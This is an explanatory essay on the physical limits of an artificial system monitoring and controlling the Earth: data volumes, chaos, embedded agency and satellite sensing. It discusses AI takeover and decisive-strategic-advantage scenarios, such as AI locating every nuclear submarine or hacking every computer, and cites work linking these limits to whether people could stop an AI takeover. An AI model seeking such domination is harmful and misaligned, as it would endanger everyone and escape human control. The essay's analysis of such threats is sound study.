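# Could an artificial system monitor and control the whole Earth? Physical limits of planetary sensing, prediction and control

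## What it means to monitor and control a planet

Planetary monitoring is the measurement of the physical condition of the Earth's air, water and ground, and of the people and machines on it. Planetary control is the use of such measurements to push that condition toward a chosen outcome. Separate organizations already do parts of the monitoring. Weather services take readings across the globe, navies listen for submarines, and nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies. Control is much rarer. People have changed the planet by raising the carbon dioxide in the air by about half since preindustrial times, but they did not do it to reach a chosen temperature.

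Writers on AI and national security now seriously ask whether an artificial system could combine the pieces, see everything that matters and act on it, because some of them expect such a system to let its owner dominate everyone else. We can answer much of this question using physics and information theory, without forecasting how capable AI will become.

### Laplace's intellect and the thermostat

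The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the extreme case of monitoring two centuries ago. His *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, describes an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse it all. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the past and the future equally well. Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would pull it off course, and got the date of its closest approach to the Sun right to about a month. Laplace wrote that a molecule of air follows laws as exact as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from human ignorance.

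Laplace followed this passage, which is often quoted as a boast about prediction, by saying that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. He then turned to probability, the subject of his essay. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) takes this to be his real point, and divides what the imagined intellect needs into laws, data and compute. A shortage of any of the three spoils the forecast. Even small errors in the laws can matter. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices*, argue that a nonlinear model (one in which effects are out of proportion to causes) can lose its value for decisions even if its dynamics differ only slightly from the real ones.

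Laplace's intellect foresees everything that will happen but does not act to change it. A thermostat measures only the temperature at one point on a wall, but it controls the temperature of the room by switching the heating on and off.

The *state* of a heated room is the list of values that describes it at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. For the air in a thirty-cubic-metre bedroom with a gas boiler, the most detailed list gives the position and velocity of every molecule, which means six numbers for each of about 7 × 10^26 molecules. This list is the *microstate*, and Laplace's intellect would need all of it. The *macrostate* keeps only averages such as temperature and pressure. A huge number of microstates share any one macrostate, and a person in the room cannot tell them apart.

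A *sensor*, such as the bedroom thermometer, measures part of the state, and an *actuator*, here the boiler with its gas valve, changes the state. Peet's university lecture slides, *Modern Control Systems*, separate two basic types of control by whether the controller measures anything. In *open loop* control, the controller follows a plan fixed in advance, like a timer that runs the boiler from six to seven every morning whatever the weather. A thermostat uses *closed loop* control, which acts on fresh measurements at every step. It subtracts the measured temperature from the desired one, opens the valve while the room is too cold, and measures again.

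A thermostat can keep a room near its target temperature without a model of the air currents, the weather outside or the occupants' habit of opening windows. Frequent measurements replace most of that knowledge, though some prediction still helps. Radiators keep giving off heat after the boiler stops, so a good thermostat shuts the valve before the room reaches its target. Peet gives a similar example of a bather who overshoots the desired temperature by turning the shower knob too fast.

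A thermostat has an easy task. It controls a single number, and opening the valve always moves that number in the same direction. Small errors stay small, whereas in the weather they grow. The boiler can supply heat faster than the walls lose it, and nobody is trying to falsify the temperature reading. Some planetary goals, such as holding down the average global temperature, look a bit like this, and others look nothing like it. What a controller has to know depends on what its owner wants it to achieve, so neither the impossibility of tracking every molecule nor the success of thermostats shows much about whether a planet can be controlled.

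### Decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and even a moral code that everybody follows, so long as monitoring and enforcement are feasible, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or a machine.

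A *decisive strategic advantage* would let one actor create a singleton. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

That is hard to check in practice. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents, which would take almost total knowledge of what they are doing. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, offers a narrower test that is easier to apply. An actor passes if it could, acting alone, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing, and if it plausibly has the political will to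 do so.

Bostrom separated the ability from the willingness to use it. Pimpale combines them, arguing that a weapon hardly counts if its owner would never use it. For example, a germ that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared an immune few might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy could consider it. The drawback of including willingness is that an election can change it while the machines stay the same. But willingness achieves nothing without the ability, which is the part that physics constrains.

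Monitoring matters because nobody can halt a project or destroy a weapon without first finding it. Nuclear-armed states rely on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that a superintelligent AI would have to undermine that ability before it gave anyone a decisive military advantage. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, says that destroying a rival's entire arsenal at once would require pinpointing all of its weapons, including submarines and mobile launchers.

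### Three claims to test

"Monitor and control the Earth" is too vague to be true or false. Three more definite claims can stand in for it.

The weather claim is that a system could control the weather at will, choosing where a hurricane comes ashore or whether a province gets rain in July. Thousands of instruments already measure the weather, and nobody is trying to hide it. The difficulties are predicting what an intervention will do and making it strong enough to work.

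The launcher claim is that a system could locate every missile submarine and every mobile missile launcher at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "transparent ocean" that would reveal nuclear submarines, and AI that might pinpoint all of a state's mobile launchers. It lists both among the capabilities that might erode nuclear deterrence, and distinguishes weapons that would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at a state's mercy from those that would let the state subdue rivals without disturbing deterrence. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) counts the ability to disable all other states' arsenals simultaneously, without unacceptable damage in return, as a decisive strategic advantage in itself.

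People inside the leading AI companies take the idea seriously too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI might devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, though he grants that this may not be feasible. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the field would then have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first deployed. The hypothetical shows what would follow from faster research, but leaves open whether the sea contains a signal for that research to find.

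The launcher claim also depends heavily on the word "every", because a single missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Suppose a state hides a total of twenty submarines and launchers, and a system can locate each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it can locate all twenty at a given moment is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

The rival-project claim is that a system could detect and stop anyone building a competing AI or a weapon of mass destruction. Of the three claims, it comes closest to Pimpale's test. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, and could then read and make sense of all electronic communications. That would expose many projects, but it would help less against a group that kept its plans off any network an outsider could reach. Grace, summarising Bostrom, writes that very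 large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones designed to be secret from the outset are hard to trace. Pruet and colleagues add that advances made inside a small datacentre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside, so AI could create new secrets as well as uncover existing ones. Once a project is detected, somebody still has to stop it, quite possibly on the territory of a state with nuclear weapons.

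Judging any of these claims means checking the same steps in order. The first is to specify which part of the Earth's state the system must track, and how finely. Sensors then have to measure that state often enough, and through any obstructions. The system has to combine and process the readings before they go out of date, and predict at least as far ahead as its own actions take to work. It also needs a rule that turns its estimates into corrections, and actuators strong enough to carry them out. The last step is to check whether the system gives its owner a decisive advantage, because it might do all of this and still leave a rival able to retaliate. Failure at any step defeats a claim unless the system can do without that step, as the thermostat does without most prediction.

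### The size of the job

A few quantities set the scale for everything that follows.

| Quantity | Value | Put another way |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area of the Earth | 5.1 × 10^14 square metres | 510 million square kilometres, 71 percent of it ocean |
| Mass of the atmosphere | 5.15 × 10^18 kilograms | about 10 tonnes of air above each square metre |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 watts | about 240 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and season |
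| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 watts | about 2.4 kilowatts per person |
| Human population | 8.3 × 10^9 | about 1.8 hectares of land each |

Scientists can calculate the mass of the atmosphere from barometer readings, because the pressure at the ground comes from the weight of the air above it. In *The Mass of the Atmosphere*, Trenberth and Smith (2005) calculated a mass of 5.1480 × 10^18 kilograms from the Earth's area, its gravity and its average surface pressure of 985.5 hectopascals. Their figure was higher than earlier ones largely because newer maps put the average height of the Earth's surface 5.5 metres lower, which leaves more room for air. Simpson (2017) arrived at 5.151 × 10^18 kilograms, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent. Water vapour, the source of all rain and snow, makes up about one part in 400 of the total.

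The Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, 6,371 kilometres, facing the Sun. Each square metre of that disc receives about 1,360 watts, and the planet reflects roughly three tenths of the total back into space. The rest drives the winds, the ocean currents and the evaporation of water, and is about 6,000 times the combined output of every power station, engine and furnace on Earth.

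## Choosing what to track, and counting the bits

The amount of data a planetary system needs depends mainly on how much detail its owner wants. A record of every air molecule would weigh far more than the atmosphere, while a list of the positions of every missile submarine and mobile launcher would fit in an email.

| Description | What it lists | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every air molecule | 1.1 × 10^44 molecules, 34.5 bits each | 4 × 10^45 bits |
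| Air flow down to the smallest eddies | 5 × 10^27 cubic millimetres, six values each | 10^30 bits |
| Kilometre grid of air, sea and land | 5 × 10^10 cells, about 20 values each | 6 × 10^13 bits (8 terabytes) |
| Video of every person | 8.3 × 10^9 streams of one megabit a second | 8 × 10^15 bits every second |
| Positions of 3,000 weapons | 49 bits each | 1.5 × 10^5 bits (18 kilobytes) |

### Every molecule of air

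A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event of probability p occurred gives −log₂ p bits, so rarer events give more. The mathematical physicist Baez (2024) uses licence plates as an example. If a plate has seven characters and each could be any digit or letter, there are 36^7 possible plates, and reading one gives about 36 bits. A reader who already knows that every plate has a digit, then three letters, then three digits learns only about 27 bits.

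The entropy of a gas is the number of bits needed to specify its microstate when its macrostate (its temperature, pressure and volume) is already known. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) illustrates this with a single molecule in a box. In a larger box the molecule could be in more places, so more bits are needed to locate it. Doubling the volume adds exactly one bit, which specifies which half of the box the molecule is in.

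In quantum mechanics, Planck's constant sets the size of the smallest meaningful cell of position and momentum. The record therefore only has to list the cells that the molecules occupy, not the infinitely many decimal places of each position.

Physicists usually state entropy in joules per kelvin, and one joule per kelvin is about 1.045 × 10^23 bits. Lemmon, Jacobsen and colleagues (2000), in *Thermodynamic Properties of Air*, give the entropy of air at 300 kelvin and normal pressure as 198.85 joules per kelvin for each mole, or 6.022 × 10^23 molecules. CoolProp, a database of fluid properties, lists the mass of a mole of air as 0.02897 kilograms. The rest is arithmetic:

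- Moles of air: 5.15 × 10^18 kg ÷ 0.02897 kg = 1.78 × 10^20
- Molecules: 1.78 × 10^20 × 6.022 × 10^23 = 1.07 × 10^44
- Bits per molecule: 198.85 × 1.045 × 10^23 ÷ (6.022 × 10^23) = 34.5
- Total: 1.07 × 10^44 × 34.5 = 3.7 × 10^45 bits

Most of the atmosphere is colder and thinner than the air in this calculation, but the two effects on entropy roughly cancel. Cooling the air to 250 kelvin lowers the entropy to 33.6 bits per molecule, while halving the pressure doubles the volume per molecule and adds one bit. As a check, Baez (2022), in *Information*, gets about 33 bits per molecule of water vapour by the same method.

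A better file format would not shrink the record. *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) presents a compression algorithm that finds the fewest bits needed to describe a microstate of a solid or liquid at finite precision. The bit count matched the thermodynamic entropy, so the figure of 34.5 bits is already the size of the record after compression.

Suppose a memory could store one bit in every silicon atom, which is far denser than any chip on sale. A silicon atom weighs almost the same as an average air molecule, so a memory with 34.5 atoms for each air molecule would weigh about 33 times as much as the atmosphere, or 1.7 × 10^20 kilograms. Erasing and rewriting it would also take energy. The record would go out of date immediately, because a molecule at sea level collides with others several billion times a second.

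### Air as a fluid

Forecasters ignore individual molecules and treat air as a fluid, with a wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at each point. In turbulent air, large eddies break up into smaller ones until they are small enough for viscosity, the air's internal friction, to turn their motion into heat. Below this size, called the Kolmogorov scale, the flow is smooth, so a finer grid would add almost nothing. *Atmospheric physics and Atmospheres of Solar-System bodies* (2018) puts the scale at around a millimetre. *Scale Dependence of Multiplier Distributions for Particle Concentration, Enstrophy and Dissipation* (2017) cites a value of 0.7 millimetres, measured two metres above a roof in a wind of six metres a second.

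The lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere hold about three quarters of its air and have a volume of 5.1 × 10^18 cubic metres, or 5.1 × 10^27 cubic millimetres. Recording six values for each cubic millimetre (three for the wind, and one each for temperature, pressure and humidity) at 32 bits a value would take about 10^30 bits. This is about 4 × 10^15 times smaller than the record of the molecules, and the imaginary silicon memory would now weigh 46 tonnes.

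The cell count is rough and changes with the weather. *The number of degrees of freedom of three-dimensional Navier--Stokes turbulence* (2009) discusses the physicist Lev Landau's estimate that the number of independent values in a turbulent flow grows as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number. The Reynolds number is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by the viscosity, so doubling the wind speed multiplies the count by almost five. Higher up, where the air is thinner and usually calmer, the smallest eddies are larger than a millimetre, so the figure of 5 × 10^27 cells is probably too high.

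Real models of the whole planet are much coarser. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, estimate that a kilometre grid with about 100 layers has 5 × 10^10 cells, which matches the Earth's 510 million square kilometres multiplied by 100. Their model also covers the ocean, soil, plants, snow and ice, and tracks 19 chemical and biological quantities in seawater alone. Its roughly 10^12 values take up eight terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The researchers have already run the model with a grid spacing of 1.25 kilometres.

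A cell one kilometre wide and 100 metres deep contains 10^17 cubic millimetres of air. The model stores one wind value for the whole cell, so it can only estimate the average effect of a gust or small cloud inside it. Klocke and colleagues chose the kilometre scale because a model that fine can calculate the main rising currents in storm clouds directly, whereas a model with a 40-kilometre grid has to represent them statistically.

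### People and weapons

One megabit a second is enough for modest video. Filming all 8.3 billion people at that rate would produce 8.3 × 10^15 bits, or about a petabyte, every second. The video would exceed the data in the entire kilometre grid in less than a hundredth of a second.

Text takes far less data than video. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries only about one bit per letter after allowing for patterns across a hundred letters, as Baez reports. If an average person speaks 15,000 words of five letters a day, a compressed transcript of everything everyone says comes to about 80 terabytes a day, roughly a millionth of the video. A map of where everyone is, to the nearest square metre, would be smaller still. The Earth's surface has 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so picking out one takes log₂(5.1 × 10^14), or about 49, bits. At 49 bits a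 person, the map takes about 50 gigabytes.

The same 49 bits can give the position of a submarine or a mobile launcher to the nearest square metre. A list of 3,000 such positions takes 18 kilobytes, and adding depth, speed and heading might double that. By contrast, Baez calculates that a complete description of one gram of water takes 500 zettabytes, or 5 × 10^23 bytes. He concludes that the amount of information in something has little to do with how useful it is. The 18 kilobytes would be far more useful to an attacker, but navies spend billions to keep such positions secret, and more storage would not help an attacker find them.

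### When a coarse description is enough

A thermostat works while measuring almost none of the microstate of its room, because the random motions of the molecules average out. An average over N independent molecules typically fluctuates by about one part in √N. For the 7 × 10^26 molecules in a bedroom, this is about four parts in 10^14, far too little for any thermometer to detect.

Some quantities can't be estimated from incomplete measurements. The essay *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* considers a function with a million yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, where a coin flip has fixed the output for every possible combination of inputs. Someone who knows the whole function and 999,950 of the inputs still faces 2^50 possible combinations. Almost exactly half of them give each answer, so the person can do no better than guess. A majority vote is much easier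 to predict. If a million voters choose at random between two candidates, the winner is already certain about 96 percent of the time when 50 votes remain uncounted. Nearly all functions with many inputs are like the coin-flip function, so quantities such as temperature, which can be estimated from incomplete measurements, are exceptions.

The essay applies this to a gas whose molecules bounce like billiard balls. Small errors in their positions spread until they ruin every large-scale prediction except those of conserved quantities, such as energy. Even a superintelligence would therefore track the energy and make the same forecast as a human physicist. *The Telephone Theorem* extends the idea to any long chain of influences and concludes that only information carried by conserved quantities and other fixed constraints survives over long distances or times.

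A controller can work with a coarse description if its target depends on averages or totals, or if it can measure again before the details it left out have a large effect. For example, a thermostat that checks the room every minute does not need to track details that will not matter for an hour.

Coarse descriptions fail when a small unseen cause has a large effect before the next correction. In weather, for example, errors in features too small for the grid eventually change the large-scale pattern. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow in this way until no amount of intelligence could predict the outcome. They grant that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better at finding them than people are. For an owner who cares about average rainfall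 over a decade, those statistics may be more useful than the forecast that chaos rules out.

Heninger and Johnson also describe two situations where even the statistics can be unpredictable. The long-run pattern may itself drift unpredictably, or the system may have several long-run patterns and settle into one depending on exactly how it starts. If a nerve cell behaved like this, a simple model of it would not be good enough, and a brain simulation would have to model proteins or even atoms. They leave open how much of the brain is like this.

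A small cause can have a large effect even without chaotic dynamics. An order to launch missiles may be only a few dozen characters long, and a monitoring system that recorded only a country's total radio traffic would miss it.

The usual theory of the atmosphere uses different physics for millimetre eddies, medium-sized waves and planet-sized currents. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) revives a 1985 proposal by Daniel Schertzer and Shaun Lovejoy that a single kind of turbulence covers the whole range. If they are right, measurements at one scale and a simple conversion rule might be enough to model motion at all the others. This would make it easier for a forecaster to estimate how gusty the air inside a grid cell is likely to be. It would not reveal where each gust is, so a weather-control system would still lack information about the particular small causes that decide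 a storm's path.

### A map inside the world

Laplace imagined an intellect that looks at the universe from outside, but a real planetary system would consist of chips, cables and power stations on the planet it was trying to describe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change and is smaller than it, so she cannot store a detailed model of all of it. A complete model would also have to include her own brain, and that part alone would be as big as the brain.

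A short counting argument gives the same result. Suppose the system's memory has n distinguishable states and the rest of the Earth has m. The memory can distinguish at most n possibilities, but the Earth, including the memory, has up to n × m possible states. A larger memory does not help, because it raises both numbers by the same factor. The memory could not even hold its own microstate. Baez gives the entropy of aluminium as about 28 joules per kelvin per mole, or nearly five bits per atom. A memory that stored one bit in each aluminium atom could therefore hold only about a fifth of its own microstate.

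Demski and Garrabrant mention a way around this. If the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions were short enough to write down, an agent could know both and still be smaller than its world, though it could work out only a small part of what followed from them.

The argument rules out only complete copies, which almost no practical goal requires. The kilometre grid describes the whole Earth, and the building that houses the computer is a small part of one cell. Demski and Garrabrant accept that any agent inside the world must use coarse models like this. They suggest keeping several models at different levels of detail and switching to a finer one when needed, though they consider how to translate between models an unsolved problem.

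A map inside the world can also fail, whatever its size, because people can react to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road elsewhere, so no map they see can be right. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who can be predicted loses, and the solution is to choose each move at random. A launcher crew could do the same by rolling dice to pick its next hiding place. A system could still find the launcher after it moved, but could not predict where it would go.

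Two rival systems would have the same trouble with each other. If each tried to predict the other by simulating it, each simulation would have to include the other system's simulation of the first, and so on without end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that this problem defeats even AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. AIXI is not itself computable, so it does not consider environments that contain another AIXI. The physicist David Wolpert has proved more general limits on devices that predict a world they belong to.

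### Where the three claims fall

The usual mistake in arguments about planetary monitoring is to change the level of detail halfway through. It might be possible to track submarines even though nobody can store the atmosphere's microstate. A model of the world's weather fits on a hard drive, but that doesn't show that anyone could steer a hurricane. AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's essay, connects chaos to whether people could stop an AI from taking over. The limits that chaos sets on forecasting matter to that question only if the takeover depends on forecasts that chaos makes unreliable, and a plan to destroy submarines depends mostly on where they are today.

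The launcher claim therefore requires storing only 18 kilobytes, and no theorem about chaos or self-reference rules that out. The claim depends almost entirely on whether sensors can locate hidden launchers before they move.

The weather claim also involves a small choice, since picking which of a thousand one-kilometre stretches of coast a hurricane will hit takes only ten bits. But describing the state that determines where it will hit takes terabytes even on the kilometre grid, and some of the causes may be too small for the grid to include. A system that aimed only to lower the planet's average temperature could ignore nearly all of this detail.

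The amount of detail the rival-project claim requires depends on the project. A uranium enrichment plant or a large datacentre covers hectares, so a list of all such sites would take kilobytes, and fairly coarse images might be enough to find many of them. A dozen people designing a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory would look the same from above as the people in the laboratory next door. They would differ in what they say, write and order, so catching them reliably might require something close to the 80-terabyte daily transcript. Recording in-person conversations would take a microphone in every room.

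## What sensors can see of the open surface, and how often

The open surface is the land, the top of the sea and whatever stands on them under open sky. It is the easiest part of the planet to measure because light and radio waves can travel from it directly to a satellite. Satellites already photograph chosen places in enough detail to tell a car from a lorry. Far more of this is physically possible than anyone has paid for, but there are a few physical limits that more money can't remove.

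### How sharp a picture can be

Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening or reflects off a mirror, so even a perfect telescope turns a point on the ground into a small blur. This is *diffraction*. The blur covers an angle of about 1.22 λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the mirror, called its *aperture*. Multiplying by the distance h gives the smallest detail the telescope can separate on the ground:

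detail = 1.22 × λ × h ÷ D

Green light has a wavelength of 550 nanometres. For a 2.4-metre mirror, the size of the Hubble Space Telescope's, at a height of 500 kilometres, the formula gives a resolution of 1.22 × 5.5 × 10^-7 × 5 × 10^5 ÷ 2.4, or 14 centimetres. That is fine enough to count the people in a square but far too coarse to recognise their faces. Software can sharpen the picture slightly but can't restore detail that didn't reach the detector.

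A satellite 500 kilometres up passes over a place in minutes. A satellite in *geostationary* orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, circles once a day as the Earth turns, so it stays over the same spot. Seeing one-metre detail from that height requires a mirror 24 metres wide. The largest mirror flown in space, on the James Webb telescope, is 6.5 metres wide.

DARPA's *MOIRE* explains that the American defence research agency considered precision mirrors of the necessary size infeasible in that orbit and tried plastic instead. Its engineers etched membranes about as thick as kitchen wrap with concentric grooves that focused light. According to DARPA's *First Folding Space Telescope Aims to "Break the Glass Ceiling"* (2013), a 20-metre optic of this kind would fold into a package about six metres across for launch. The membranes were 55 percent efficient, compared with nearly 90 percent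 for glass. The project was a ground experiment and has ended.

China has launched the sharpest geostationary cameras so far. *No Place to Hide*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists one launched in 2015 with 50-metre detail and two later ones thought to reach 15 metres. It suggests that a fourth, Yaogan-41, launched in December 2023, might approach 2.5 metres, enough to track objects the size of a car. By the formula above, that would require a mirror nearly ten metres wide, but the nose cone of the rocket that carried Yaogan-41 is about five metres across. Unless the mirror unfolds in orbit, the 2.5-metre estimate is probably too optimistic, or it refers to the width of ground covered by one pixel, which can be smaller than the finest detail the mirror can resolve.

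Air turbulence limits a long exposure from space to a resolution of about five centimetres. Turbulence bends light by roughly five millionths of a radian, which badly blurs the stars for a telescope on the ground. But most turbulent air lies within ten kilometres of the surface, and over that distance the bend shifts a ray by only five centimetres, however far away the camera is. Similarly, print stays legible under tracing paper laid flat on the page, but not when the reader holds the paper up to one eye. A camera at 500 kilometres would need a seven-metre mirror before turbulence limited its resolution more than diffraction did.

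### Too little light, too much cloud

A camera also needs enough light. In full sunshine, a patch of ordinary ground 14 centimetres square sends about 25 million visible photons a second into a 2.4-metre mirror 500 kilometres above it. The satellite moves over the ground at seven kilometres a second, so it passes the patch in 20 millionths of a second and catches about 500 photons. Photons arrive at random, so a count of 500 typically varies by √500, or about 22. The resulting grain of 4 or 5 percent is tolerable, and cameras reduce it by following the patch for longer.

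A full moon is about 400,000 times dimmer than the Sun, so by moonlight the same camera would catch one photon from the patch in about 800 passes. By staying pointed at the patch, it could collect the same 500 photons in eight seconds, but in that time it could have swept past 56 kilometres of other ground.

Cloud limits a camera more than darkness does, because a longer exposure can make up for low light but not for cloud. In *Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS*, King, Platnick and colleagues used more than a decade of data from an instrument on two NASA satellites and found cloud over about 67 percent of the Earth, 55 percent of the land and 72 percent of the ocean, with almost no difference between day and night. NASA's *Cloudy Earth* reports that under 10 percent of the sky over the ocean is completely clear at any one time.

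Half the planet is in darkness at any moment, and about a third of the lit half is free of cloud. Ordinary cameras covering every point on Earth at once would therefore see about a sixth of the surface. Over land, if each day's cloud were independent of the day before, five daily photographs would give a 95 percent chance of at least one clear view of a given place. But cloud lingers for weeks in a wet season, and someone who wants to move a missile unseen can use the forecast to choose a cloudy day.

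### What radar and heat sensors add

Radar uses radio waves a few centimetres long, which pass through cloud, and it works at night because it supplies its own illumination. Infrared sensors also work at night, because warm objects give off infrared light. Both use longer wavelengths than a camera does, so by the diffraction formula they resolve less detail with an aperture of the same size.

| Wavelength | Finest detail from 500 km with a 2.4 m aperture | Aperture for 1 m detail from geostationary orbit |
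|---|---|---|
| Green light, 0.55 micrometres | 14 centimetres | 24 metres |
| Mid-wave infrared, 4 micrometres | 1 metre | 175 metres |
| Long-wave infrared, 10 micrometres | 2.5 metres | 440 metres |
| Radar, 3 centimetres | 7.6 kilometres | 1,300 kilometres |

The limit in the last row would make radar useless for finding vehicles, but *synthetic aperture radar* overcomes it. The satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records each echo's timing, strength and phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). A computer then combines the echoes as if one enormous antenna had received them all. *The Remarkable Story of Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by ICEYE, a Finnish company that builds such satellites, describes aiming the radar at one spot for 30 seconds. In that time the satellite travels 225 kilometres, which becomes the antenna's effective length.

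The finest detail along the flight path is then λ ÷ 2Δθ, where Δθ is the angle through which the satellite's view of the spot turns during the recording. With a three-centimetre wave and an angle of 0.07 radians (four degrees), that is 21 centimetres. The formula does not include distance, but in practice distance matters because it weakens the echo. The pulse spreads out on the way down and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. From geostationary orbit, it would be about 15 million times fainter than from 570 kilometres.

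China has flown a radar there anyway, on its Ludi Tance-4 satellite, launched in August 2023. CSIS gives the radar's resolution as 20 metres. Chen reports in *Chinese radar images confirm US military fears* that China has released the satellite's pictures of an oil tanker in the South China Sea, 340 metres long and 60 wide. At 20 metres per pixel, the tanker covers about 17 pixels by 3, and a missile launcher would fit inside one pixel.

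Sharper radar images also cover less ground, because a satellite that dwells on one spot does not image the area around it. The European Space Agency's *ICEYE full archive and tasking* lists image widths of 5 kilometres in spot mode, 30 in a continuous strip and 100 in a coarser scan.

Infrared sensors show which machines are running. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026 to measure "what is operating, what's idle" at sites such as refineries and power plants (SatVu, 2026). The satellite entered commercial service that June with 3.5-metre resolution, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Such heat measurements are useful evidence for the rival-project claim because a datacentre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it must release.

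A hot enough object can stand out even if it is far smaller than a pixel. At a wavelength of four micrometres, burning ground at 1,000 kelvin shines about 4,500 times as brightly as ground at room temperature. A fire five metres square fills 1/400 of a pixel 100 metres square, but at night it makes the whole pixel about twelve times brighter. A fire satellite can therefore use large pixels and cover a wide area, but a parked launcher with a cold engine doesn't stand out from its surroundings in this way.

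### How many satellites it takes

Suppose a satellite at 500 kilometres can usefully view any place from which it appears at least 30 degrees above the horizon. At lower angles hills and buildings get in the way, and the light crosses more air. Let R be the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. The area in view is a circle whose radius, as an angle at the Earth's centre, is:

arccos(R cos 30° ÷ (R + 500)) − 30° = 6.6°

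This is about 730 kilometres on the ground. The circle covers 1.7 million square kilometres, which is (1 − cos 6.6°) ÷ 2, or 0.33 percent, of the Earth's surface. Dividing the Earth's surface area by the circle's area gives 304 satellites for a continuous line of sight to everywhere.

The true number is higher because circles cannot cover a surface without overlapping. Even the most efficient pattern takes 21 percent more of them, which brings the total to about 370. Satellites can't hold that pattern either, because orbits that reach high latitudes bunch together there and spread out over the equator. Raising the satellites to 1,000 kilometres lowers the minimum to about 100, since each then reaches 1 percent of the Earth, but each mirror must be twice as wide to resolve the same detail.

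A few hundred satellites is now a realistic number. ICEYE builds 50 a year and aims to build 100 a year by 2027 (ICEYE, 2026). But a line of sight to a place means only that a satellite could point at it. A five-kilometre radar spot covers about 1/67,000 of the circle within the satellite's reach.

For satellites that each sweep a continuous strip, the average time between views of the same place is the area of the Earth divided by the number of satellites, the width of the strip and the speed over the ground. The formula can be checked against FireSat, a new set of satellites for spotting wildfires, whose strip is 1,500 kilometres wide according to Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans Wildfire Monitoring Constellation Launch*. With 50 satellites the formula gives 16 minutes, close to the 20 minutes that the builder, Muon Space, promises for more than 50 satellites in *FireSat Constellation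 Unveiled*. Radar satellites with a 30-kilometre strip would need fifty times as many, about 2,500, to return as often, and all of them would have to transmit continuously. Small radar satellites run on solar panels and batteries and transmit for only part of each orbit.

The most demanding version is a picture of all land every second, in one-metre pixels. The land area is 1.49 × 10^14 square metres, so at 24 bits a pixel for colour, the pictures would produce 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or 450 terabytes, every second. That is a little under half the rate of the video of every person on Earth. One of ICEYE's newest satellites can send data down at up to 700 megabits a second, according to ICEYE (2025), and the raw stream would fill five million such links. Compression would greatly reduce the data to be sent, since most ground looks the same from one second to the next, but the cameras would still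 have to take every picture. The camera at the Rubin Observatory in Chile, the largest in astronomy, has 3.2 billion pixels, so about 47,000 cameras of that size would have to be pointing at land at every moment.

From geostationary orbit, DARPA's membrane telescope would have had about 40 percent of the Earth in view, but it would have filmed only a square ten kilometres on a side, at one frame a second. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's MOIRE* reports a cost goal of under $500 million per telescope. Filming all land in such squares would take 1.5 million telescopes. At $500 million each, they would cost about $750 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. Putting more detectors behind each telescope would greatly reduce that cost. No law of physics rules out the project, and cheap rockets and robotic factories would keep making it cheaper, but its cameras still could not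 see through cloud.

### What is watching now

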